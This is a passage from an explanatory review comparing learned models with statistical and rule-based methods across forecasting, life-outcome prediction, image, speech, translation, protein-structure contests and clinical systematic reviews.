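Pretrained forecasters take pooling further by learning from series unrelated to the user's own. The two most widely used leaderboards for them are GIFT-Eval, which consists mostly of single series, and fev-bench, which also has tasks with outside variables. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports standings as of September 2026 for models that forecast new series without further training. GIFT-Eval's main score measures error across the whole range of predicted outcomes and divides it by the seasonal naive rule's error. The larger t0 model scores 0.474, a little under half the naive rule's error, which puts it third and within 4% of the leader. It is also third on fev-bench, with a skill score of 46.7, two points behind the leader. These standings were reported by the company that makes the t0 models, The Forecasting Company.

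Outside variables helped here too, raising the smaller t0 model's skill score by 6.3 points on 30 fev-bench tasks. These were variables whose future values are known in advance, such as planned promotions.

Ordinary statistical methods also beat the seasonal naive rule. In M5, exponential smoothing had 21% less error than the rule. Leaderboard scores that compare a model with this rule are therefore a poor guide to the model's lead over a good ARIMA or exponential smoothing model, even when it halves the rule's error.

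In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) trained ARIMA, exponential smoothing and XGBoost on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data from 30 public datasets. They compared these methods and the seasonal naive rule with six pretrained models from three families, used without further training. The break-even point is the smallest amount of training data with which one of the older methods matches the best pretrained model.

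On 16 of the 30 datasets, the older methods never caught up with the pretrained models. On six they caught up using at most 5% of the data, and on eight they needed between 20% and all of it. On two of those eight, the pretrained models were ahead again once the older methods had all the data, so the pretrained models won on 18 datasets overall. The naive rule, exponential smoothing or ARIMA won on the other 12, and the boosted trees won on none.

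| Dataset | Best pretrained model (MASE) | Best older method (MASE) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 0.381 | 1.291 (XGBoost) |
| M4 hourly series | 0.738 | 0.996 (ARIMA) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.742 | 1.615 (naive) |
| M3 monthly series | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) |

The older methods caught up early mostly on smooth series that change slowly, such as exchange rates, where extending the latest values is hard to beat. Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model for series with fewer than 700 training points and a seasonal pattern, but an older method overtook it on five of the ten series that fit this description once enough history had accumulated. Jerome and Simon could not predict the outcome for other series. A model that used four properties of the data guessed the right category 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing that the pretrained models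 would stay ahead. Training the pretrained models further on the user's own data rarely helped. It improved accuracy by more than 5% on three datasets and reduced it by more than 5% on 11.

Several design choices favoured the pretrained models. These models always received the full history as input, even when the older methods had trained on only 2% of it. Jerome and Simon did not tune the older methods, and they capped the seasonal cycle for ARIMA and exponential smoothing at 24 steps. Weekly influenza data has a 52-week cycle, so these two methods could not represent the yearly pattern. The better one had a MASE of 2.760, compared with 1.767 for the best pretrained model. The researchers also averaged collections of related series into a single series, which removed the pooling across series that had helped boosted trees win M5.

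The pretrained models may also have trained on the test data, a problem known as benchmark contamination, which would bias the comparison. Jerome and Simon used public datasets from earlier forecasting benchmarks, and their protocol includes no check for this. Developers draw on much the same public series, and some add private collections that outsiders cannot inspect. Any overlap would favour the pretrained models over ARIMA, which does not learn from other series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory avoided this problem by testing on economic data from after the end of training, and found that TimesFM-3 had no significant advantage over ARIMA.

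Private data also reduce the risk. In *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained networks on prices they collected from Polish websites for more than 100 used phone and laptop models. For forecasts one to seven days ahead, all methods had errors of around 0.72%, and repeating the last price was competitive, partly because the researchers had replaced each price with a 30-day average, which barely changes in a week. One year ahead, the best network's error was 8.51%, compared with 14.94% for the best statistical method. The data cover just over three years, so the one-year forecasts were tested on only a short stretch of market history. Some of the researchers also work for a company that rents out electronics, and the data are not public.

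### Life outcomes

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 had far less data per question. It drew on a study that followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and oversampled unmarried parents. Teams used data collected from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. The data had 12,943 columns but only 4,242 families.

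In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) compared predictions from 160 teams, whose methods ranged from conventional statistics to machine learning. They found that even the most accurate entries predicted poorly and barely improved on a regression with four variables that an expert in the field had chosen.

One explanation is that much of a teenager's life depends on things that happen after age nine. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, suggests that life trajectories may be inherently unpredictable over a six-year gap, and adds that machine learning works best when the future resembles the past. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of the errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique. If some techniques had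 found patterns that others missed, the errors should have differed more between techniques. But all the teams had the same families and variables, so this result cannot show whether the errors came from true randomness, missing variables or too little data.

The sample was small for methods that need many cases. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the training data as 6%. Even with all 4,242 families, that would be about 250 evictions, or one for every 50 columns. Logistic regression needed 20 to 50 events per variable in van der Ploeg's simulations. A team could solve this problem only by discarding nearly all the columns, which the expert had in effect already done.

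Six outcomes might also have been an unlucky choice. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average:

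R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of always predicting the average)

The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Its median gain in R² over a one-variable regression was 0.01. A program picked that variable for its correlation with the outcome. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06. The one-variable regression beat the selected model on 31% of outcomes, even though it was one of the candidates. With so few families, the researchers often could not tell which candidate was best.

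Where the complex models did show a large gain, a simple regression could match it with one more well-chosen variable. For height at age 15, the one-variable regression used the child's sex and had an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the best complex procedure. Adding height at age nine raised the simple regression's R² to 0.62.

Cantrell and colleagues may have missed some patterns because their procedure kept at most 50 variables, chosen one at a time by their correlation with the outcome. Two variables that matter only in combination, as in the exclusive-or example, would probably not have been selected. They also did not test pretrained models for tables such as TabPFN, which do well on small samples, and they say it is an open question how such models would perform. So far they have used only half of the families, and they plan to repeat the analysis on the other half.

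Data on more families would probably improve the predictions, but asking better questions might improve them more. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study by Sivak and colleagues (2026) in which data from a small survey gave better predictions of who would have or adopt a child than large government registries did. This was largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

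## Contests on images, speech, translation and protein structure

In the contests on sales and life outcomes, teams started from variables that people had already defined, such as price or household income. Photographs, recordings, sentences and proteins don't come with such variables, and until about 2010 the best methods in all four fields used variables or rules that specialists had refined for decades. Learned models overtook these methods between 2012 and 2020, mostly in open contests that developers of the older methods also entered.

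### Images: the 2012 ImageNet challenge

Entrants in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The main measure was the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label was not among a method's five guesses.

The leading early entries worked in three steps:

1. Take many small patches of the photograph and describe each with a formula that people designed. SIFT, the best known, divides a patch into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers.
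2. Summarise all the patches in one long list of numbers. A common choice was the Fisher vector, which records how a photograph's patches differ from typical ones.
3. Train a linear classifier, which gives each category a weighted sum of those numbers.

People had designed the way these systems described an image, and the labelled photographs mainly determined the final weights. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, describes a winning entry of this kind by the company NEC and calls 2012 a turning point. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, which learned its own description of the image from the pixels.

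| Test photographs | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Sparse coding (patches described with a learned dictionary) | 28.2% |
| 2010 | SIFT and Fisher vectors | 25.7% |
| 2010 | Toronto network | 17.0% |
| 2012 | Best rival entry (Fisher vectors, linear classifiers) | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Toronto networks, averaged | 15.3% |

An average of several deep networks won the next year. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) reported in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* that accuracy rose significantly when they deepened a network to between 16 and 19 layers. In the 2014 contest, their team came first in locating objects and second in classifying them. The features their networks had learned also gave leading results on image collections other than ImageNet.

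By 2015 the winner's top-5 error was below 4%, and the contest ended in 2017. Learned networks still dominate image recognition in 2026, although many no longer use convolution. The contest scores somewhat overstated the networks' accuracy. In 2019 researchers at Berkeley collected new test photographs by closely following the original procedure. The models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these than on the original photographs, but their ranking hardly changed.

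### What a network learns from a picture of a bicycle

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies each brightness value by the weight above it and adds up the results. For example, every row of a 3 × 3 filter might have the weights −1, 0 and 1. Where a dark bicycle frame meets a white wall, the brightness values in each row might be 10, 10 and 200, so each row gives 190 and the total is 570. On the blank wall every value is 200, and the total is zero. The filter therefore detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. The weights start out random and are adjusted during training rather than chosen by hand.

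The next layer applies filters to the outputs of the first. A filter with large weights for edges whose direction turns gradually gives a high value on a piece of tyre. A later layer can combine such arcs with spokes into a wheel, and a still later one can combine two wheels and a frame into a bicycle. Theory predicts that feature learning works well when a task can be built up from simple steps in this way. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked for the image patches that produced the highest output from each unit of a similar network. They found corners and coloured edges in the second layer, textures in the third, parts such as dog faces in the fourth and whole objects in the fifth.

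A programmer writing rules for recognising a bicycle might start with "two round wheels of equal size". But a wheel looks like an ellipse from an angle and a thin strip from the front, and a passer-by may hide half of it. The programmer would also have to define "round" in terms of pixel values, which change with the light. People recognise bicycles without knowing how they do it, so they cannot write down the rules. The Toronto network had about 60 million weights, far more than anyone could set by hand.

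Many networks also do not progress so neatly from edges to parts to objects. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them as "elephant". Texture was apparently enough to classify most contest photographs correctly, so a network could score highly without recognizing shapes.

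### Speech: replacing one component

A speech recogniser of the 2000s had two main parts. A hidden Markov model described each word as a sequence of short sound states, with probabilities for staying in a state or moving to the next. An acoustic model then scored how well each slice of sound, about a fortieth of a second long, fitted each state. The standard acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture:

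p(x | s) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)

Here x is a short list of numbers describing the slice, s is a state, and each N is a bell curve in many dimensions. Engineers designed the formulas that compute x, basing them partly on human hearing. The older method also learned its weights and curves from data, but people had fixed the form of the model.

The deep-learning system kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the mixture model with a deep network. The network takes several neighbouring slices of sound at once and outputs the probability of each state given the sound, p(s | x). The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state, p(x | s), so engineers divide the network's output by how common each state is to get a score proportional to it. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.10 and a rare consonant 0.02. If silence makes up 20% of all slices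 and the consonant 0.1%, their scores are 0.5 and 20, so the consonant fits the sound far better.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from four research groups. Both kinds of model in the comparisons below had the same training data.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error, Gaussian mixture | Error, deep network |
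|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The networks made between 7% and 32% fewer errors than the Gaussian-mixture systems. All four groups had recently succeeded with deep networks, so the collected results may leave out failures. But the older systems were well tuned, and some of the same groups had spent years improving them, so they were probably not weak baselines. The networks also depended on the older method, because engineers used a Gaussian-mixture system to label each slice of the training speech.

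Hinton and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the shape of the data. Points near the surface of a sphere are easy to describe with the right equation, but a mixture of bell curves needs a great many curves to cover the surface. They argued that speech is similar, because a few movements of the mouth and throat produce a sound that takes many numbers to record.

Many speech recognisers now use a single network to turn sound directly into text, but they still make mistakes. The organisers of a 2025 translation contest transcribed YouTube clips with Whisper, a network from OpenAI, and had to replace some transcripts because they contained text that was not in the audio or lacked punctuation.

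### Translation: rules, phrases and networks

The first of three generations of translation software used rules. Apertium, an open-source system, analyses the form of each word, settles ambiguous readings, looks the words up in a bilingual dictionary, rearranges groups of words and adds the correct endings. Trosterud (2012) shows this pipeline for translating Northern Sámi, an indigenous language of northern Scandinavia, into Norwegian. Given the German sentence *ich habe den Hund gesehen*, such a program would first produce "I have the dog seen", and a reordering rule would then move the verb.

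Phrase-based statistical systems became the dominant approach to machine translation in the 2000s. They extracted millions of phrase pairs from existing human translations. To translate a new sentence, they searched for the output with the highest weighted sum of a few scores, such as how often translators had rendered each phrase that way and how common the resulting word sequence was. People chose which scores to use, while the phrases and probabilities came from the data. A neural system replaces the phrase list and separate scores with one network that takes the whole source sentence as input and produces the translation word by word.

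In translation, the shift to neural systems came in 2016 at WMT, an annual contest. For news texts, 24 institutions submitted 102 systems across 12 translation directions. Each judge ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, which yields ten pairwise comparisons, according to the organisers' slides (WMT, 2016). About 150 judges spent 939 hours ranking. The University of Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight directions, and in seven of them its system was the best, or tied for best, among entries restricted to the supplied training data. Google replaced its phrase-based system with a neural one in the same year and reported that human raters found 60% fewer errors in the neural translations, though on isolated, simple sentences.

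The latest contests mainly compare learned systems with one another. *North Small Translate* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, describes machine translation as having "almost fully transitioned" to large language models. In the 2025 WMT contest, professional annotators marked the errors in translations for 15 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 pairs, while human translations were in the top group in only six. The systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and grammatical gender.

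Such results depend on how entries are judged. The 2025 entry that ranked first by automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with the human annotators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports one automatic judge's ranking of the 2026 entries, in which translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft had an average rank of 1.3 and those that people wrote from scratch had 13.3. This might mean that correcting drafts produces better work, or that the automatic judge ranks text higher when it resembles machine output. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly all entries and to publish no preliminary automatic rankings.

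People still build rule-based translation systems for languages with little translated text. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) reproduces a programme with roughly two dozen system descriptions, one of which covers a set of Apertium rules for Northern Sámi and English. Two specialists wrote a first version of such a system for German and Northern Sámi in only about 100 hours.

Hand-written resources can also help a learned model. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, tested four languages spoken in Russia, for which linguists have written dictionaries and programs that analyse word forms. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, translated 68 sentences per language into English, and a linguist accepted the translations that conveyed the meaning.

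| Help given to the model | Accepted, out of 272 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Dictionary entries and word analyses in the prompt | 43 |
| The same resources as tools the model can call | 55 |

Without help, the model often produced a fluent but unrelated sentence. For a Moksha sentence meaning "His chin trembled", it wrote "The sun is setting." The dictionary accounts for most of the gain. In Udmurt, whose dictionary has no English translations, adding the analyses to the prompt left the count at four. Even with tools, the linguist rejected 80% of the translations, and translation into the four languages failed under every condition. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen tested only open models of at most 27 billion parameters, so a larger model might need the rules less. They also did not test a purely rule-based translator.

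### Proteins: from fragments to AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can measure these shapes in the laboratory, but this can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested whether computers can predict the shapes instead. Every two years the organisers release the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have not yet published, and independent assessors later compare the predictions with the laboratory measurements.

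The usual score is the GDT:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their measured position when the two structures are laid on top of each other, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) If 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the amino acids fall within the four distances, the score is 83.75.

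If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, so no program can try them all. Rosetta, developed in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was among the best of the older methods. It narrowed the search in the following way:

1. Cut the chain into overlapping windows of three or nine amino acids.
2. For each window, collect the shapes that similar stretches have in known proteins.
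3. Start with a stretched-out chain and give a random window one of its collected shapes.
4. Compute an energy score for the whole chain. Keep the change if the score falls, and occasionally if it rises.
5. Repeat thousands of times from many starting points, then refine the best candidates atom by atom.

The energy score combined physical terms, such as penalties for overlapping atoms and rewards for hydrogen bonds, with statistics from known structures. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* describes a model of one small protein, produced with this score at CASP6 in 2004, that was 1.5 ångströms from the measured structure. Such successes were rare. For proteins unlike any known structure, the best groups' typical GDT was around 40 or lower until 2016.

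Progress then came from evolutionary data. Biologists can line up the sequences of the same protein from many species in a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. For example, some species may have a positive charge at position 12 and a negative one at position 57, while others have the charges reversed. Statisticians had already written formulas to find such pairs. In 2018 the first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold used a neural network to predict distances between amino acids from such patterns and reached a GDT of nearly 60 on the difficult proteins.

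At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 out of 100 on the hardest targets, and its median score over all targets was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group, Baker's. By then Baker's group combined Rosetta with a neural network, so AlphaFold 2 beat another partly learned method. Its lead over methods that used only physics and fragments was probably larger.

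### Where protein prediction stands

Predicting the structure of single proteins is now close to solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target in 2024, although irregular segments and shapes that change when proteins bind remained difficult. Complexes of several proteins are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30% of these targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to antigens, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of the challenging ones correctly.

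CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a plateau and lists areas where learned methods still fell short. For RNA and DNA, learned methods were usually no better than classical ones, and both failed badly when no related structure was known. The organisers say new learned methods for these molecules are appearing quickly.

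Drug designers need to know a small molecule's binding pose, which is how it sits in a protein's pocket. Classical docking programs try many positions and score each with a formula for shape, hydrogen bonds and similar effects. In 2023 Martin Buttenschoen and colleagues at Oxford compared five learned methods with two docking programs. None of the learned methods beat the docking programs on proteins unlike their training data, and some of their poses were physically impossible, with overlapping atoms. A year later, AlphaFold 3 beat a standard docking program on the same test set. In CASP16, however, learned methods often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially for molecules with few known relatives. That result does not show that docking is still ahead on unfamiliar molecules, because it compares learned methods with laboratory measurements.

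CASP17 ended with a conference in Rome around the beginning of December 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including one for immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel with additional evolutionary data and picks the best candidate. The article relies on the supercomputer centre as its source and gives only rankings, which do not show whether anyone now predicts antibody complexes well.

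General-purpose AI agents have also begun to predict structures. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, gave 12 of them CASP16 targets and barred them from using other neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 without. On targets with no similar known structure, the agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 even with the databases. Rosetta's energy score and a traditional physics formula picked the better of two attempts by the same agent barely more often than chance. Such formulas work best on nearly correct structures, so they may be poorly suited to rough predictions. CASP16's answers have been public for some time, so the agents may know some of them from training. Ouyang makes a similar argument about general models in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*.

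### Data, computing power and built-in structure

All the methods in the 2010 ImageNet comparison had the same labelled photographs, so the network's lead of 8.7 percentage points over SIFT and Fisher vectors did not come from extra labels. In 2012, a single Toronto network trained on the contest data had a top-5 error of about 18.2%, 8 percentage points lower than the best rival's. Using more computing power to average five networks reduced the error to 16.4%. Adding two networks first trained on a larger collection of 15 million photographs reduced it to 15.3%.

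The single network also depended on computing power, training for five to six days on two graphics cards. Researchers had used smaller convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since about 1990, but the approach needed more photographs and more powerful hardware before it worked on ordinary pictures.

Convolution is a hand-specified structure that saves many weights by reusing each filter across the whole picture. The first layer of the Toronto network has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,944 weights including one bias term per filter. The layer has about 290,000 outputs. If each had its own weights for its own patch, the layer would need about 106 million, and if each were connected to every pixel, about 44 billion.

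More data can replace some of this structure. In 2020 researchers at Google trained vision transformers, which make much weaker assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on 300 million photographs, they matched or beat the convolutional networks.

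In speech recognition, the deep network used training data more efficiently than the Gaussian mixture model. On telephone conversations, its error was 18.5% after training on 309 hours of speech, while the Gaussian mixture needed 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%.

Phrase-based statistical systems translated better than neural ones when training data were scarce. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained both kinds of system on increasing portions of the same English–Spanish text and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

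| Words of training text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With all the data, the phrase-based system could narrow the gap by using a larger model of ordinary Spanish, which raised its score to 30.4. These neural systems were trained from scratch, whereas today's language models have already trained on text in many languages. That earlier training lets them translate from a small amount of parallel text. Qwen did so badly on Moksha because the language is rare in any text collection.

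Every group at CASP14 had access to the public database of measured protein structures, so AlphaFold 2's lead came mostly from its design and computing power. The design includes a good deal of human knowledge. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates each entry using the entries that link the pair to a third amino acid, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. It also takes an alignment of evolutionarily related sequences as input, and its accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. This fits CASP's list of remaining weak spots, which includes viral proteins with few known relatives. Antibodies are a similar case because the body produces new ones in response to each infection, so an antibody and its target have no long shared history in which matching changes could build up.

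## Systematic reviews of published comparisons

Contests cover only some problems, and most comparisons of learned and hand-specified methods appear in journal articles, in which one team fits both kinds of model to its own data. Medicine produces many of these articles because doctors have long used regression formulas to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of dying after surgery. In a systematic review, reviewers collect such articles under rules they set beforehand, including which databases to search and which studies to exclude.

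### Pooling and grading

Reviews give their best evidence when they use head-to-head comparisons, in which both methods predict the same outcome for the same patients. AUCs from different groups of patients are hard to compare, because some groups are much easier to rank than others. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach cancer surgery, reports a pooled AUC of 0.846 for two learned models and 0.775 for four regression models from other studies. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, on a stroke treatment, reports a higher average AUC for regression (0.83) than for learned models (0.81), whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. Differences between the groups of patients could explain either gap.

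Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, therefore took the difference between the two methods within each study and then averaged the differences. They first converted each AUC to another scale:

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

Improvements near the maximum AUC of 1 are harder to achieve, and the logit scale counts them as larger. A rise from 0.75 to 0.80 counts as 0.29, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as 0.75. The researchers weighted each comparison by the square root of the number of test patients, so a test on 10,000 patients counted ten times as much as a test on 100. Their model also accounted for the dependence between comparisons from the same paper.

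They then graded every comparison for risk of bias with five questions:

- Did the study test the models in a biased or unclear way?
- Did it let the data select the variables for only one of the methods?
- Did it treat continuous variables, such as age, differently for the two methods?
- Did it give the methods different variables to choose from?
- Did it correct for a rare outcome with only one of them?

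A comparison had a low risk of bias only if the answer to all five questions was a clear no. The high-risk group therefore includes some comparisons that may have been fair but were badly described.

### Logistic regression in clinical prediction

Christodoulou and colleagues included 71 of the 927 articles they found, all published between January 2016 and August 2017. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate variables and eight events per variable. The review left out studies of images, signals and other data with very many variables, where learned models would be most likely to have an advantage. It also left out articles that introduced a new method.

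Of the 71 studies, 58 reported usable AUCs, which gave 282 comparisons. The last column below shows the AUC that each pooled difference implies for a learned model if the regression's AUC were 0.75.

| Comparisons | Number | Lead of learned models, logit scale (95% interval) | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 |
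| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 |

Learned models had an advantage only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias. The most common problem was testing, which was unclear or potentially biased in 48 of the 71 studies. Some teams tuned their models or selected variables using all the data, including the test cases, which is a form of data leakage. A flexible model probably benefits more from such leakage than a regression does, which would explain why the advantage appeared only in the high-risk comparisons.

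The title of Christodoulou and colleagues' review is somewhat stronger than its results support. They found no evidence of a benefit, which is weaker than evidence that the methods perform equally well. The interval for the comparisons at low risk of bias is just wide enough to include a lead of 0.18 on the logit scale, the same as the boosted trees' lead in the loan benchmark (0.750 against 0.715), or an equally large deficit. The average also includes single decision trees, which 30 of the studies used and which did worse than the other learned methods.

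### Two reviews of cancer survival

Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction*, reviewed 21 observational studies of cancer survival that compared the Cox model with machine learning models, most often random forests. They pooled the seven studies that reported an AUC or C-index with a confidence interval. The two kinds of model performed about equally well, with a standardised difference of 0.01 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.03).

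About three weeks later, *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared C-indices from 39 studies and reported that machine learning improved predictions for every type of cancer except cervical cancer.

The reviews disagree partly because they define machine learning differently. O'Donnell and colleagues counted Cox models with shrunken coefficients as machine learning, whereas Christodoulou and colleagues had counted the equivalent logistic models as regression. O'Donnell's team also compared scores in a table without pooling the differences, and included articles that introduced a new method, which usually performed best. The team suspects that biased study design and publication bias partly explain the new methods' results.

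Some of the largest gains in the review's table come from small studies. Among 499 thyroid cancer patients, the Cox model had a C-index of 0.577 and the best method 0.862. Among 367 melanoma patients, the figures were 0.493 and 0.653. A Cox model at 0.493 ranks patients slightly worse than chance, so beating it means little. Many of the reviewed studies used genetic data, which can contain more variables than patients, and the ordinary Cox model has no stable solution then. Analysts who wanted a competitive regression would have shrunk its coefficients.

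### Additive models against neural networks

Outside medicine, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets, nearly half of them from environmental and agricultural science. A generalised additive model adds up one smooth curve per variable, so it is a stronger baseline than a straight-line regression.

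The papers' own verdicts favoured neural networks on 27% of the datasets and additive models on 19%. They called the two equal on 9% and gave no clear verdict on the rest. Doohan and colleagues preferred to analyse the reported scores. For datasets with an AUC, they computed

ln((1 − AUC of additive model) / (1 − AUC of network))

which is positive when the network is better. If the additive model has 0.80 and the network 0.84, the result is ln(0.20 / 0.16), or 0.22. They made similar ratios for two measures of error in predicting quantities. On none of the three measures did either method have a consistent lead.

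Sample size mattered only for the AUC, and mainly in older papers. Additive models did better on datasets with up to 350 cases until about 2017, and networks were slightly ahead on those with 2,800 or more until about 2015. In more recent papers, there was no significant link between sample size and which method did better. Better tuning of both methods might explain the change, but the papers describe their tuning too poorly to check this.

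The 111 datasets with AUCs came from only 37 papers, and a team that found networks better on one dataset usually found them better on another. After allowing for year, field, sample size and the other recorded features, 97% of the remaining variation lay between papers. The field or the team's working habits may therefore have affected the outcome more than anything the reviewers could record about the data.

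The networks were also mostly small. Among the 35% of datasets for which papers gave enough detail, the median network had 21 parameters outside its input layer. This review is evidence about the networks applied researchers typically fitted and has little bearing on boosted trees or pretrained models.

### Whether the studies were too small

One objection to these studies is that they had too few patients and too few variables to show an advantage for machine learning, and their sample sizes support it. The median study in Christodoulou's review had eight events per variable, fewer than even logistic regression needed in van der Ploeg's simulations. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examined 62 cancer articles from 2019 and found that the methods that need the most data had the fewest events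 per variable. The median was 8 for regression models, 3.4 for single machine learning models, and 1.7 for ensembles such as random forests.

Larger studies can test this objection. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies that used routine clinical data from pregnancies, with a median sample of 18,201 and a largest sample of nearly 16 million. In the studies that reported both, the reviewers compared the best machine learning model with the best logistic regression. The difference was not significant for preterm birth (p = 0.07) or for babies small for their gestational age (p = 0.31), but machine learning did better for stillbirth (p = 0.03). One p-value of 0.03 among three tests is modest evidence. The machine learning models also had more chances to produce a high score, because the 90 studies included 1,163 of them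 and only 276 other models.

O'Donnell's table contains large samples too. In a 2021 study, Shengqiang Chi and colleagues fitted the same methods to four cancers, with these C-indices:

| Cancer | Patients | Cox model | Random forest | Boosting | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 181,249 | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.783 | 0.805 |
| Breast | 154,401 | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.764 | 0.809 |
| Lung | 28,927 | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.728 |
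| Colorectal | 11,098 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.753 | 0.782 |

The deep network beat the Cox model every time, by 0.004 to 0.021, and boosting lost every time. The network's lead was smallest in the largest group. Otieno and colleagues had likewise found almost no difference between methods on the full Swedish stroke registry.

Some large studies report a larger advantage for machine learning. *Explainable machine learning can outperform Cox regression predictions and provide insights* (Moncada-Torres, van Maaren and colleagues, 2021) drew its conclusion from 36,658 breast cancer patients in the Netherlands Cancer Registry. O'Donnell's table includes a study of 128,061 colorectal cancer patients with 0.898 for a learned model and 0.731 for Cox regression. Chi's best model for the same cancer reached only 0.782, so that study's large gap may reflect a different outcome or a flaw in the test.

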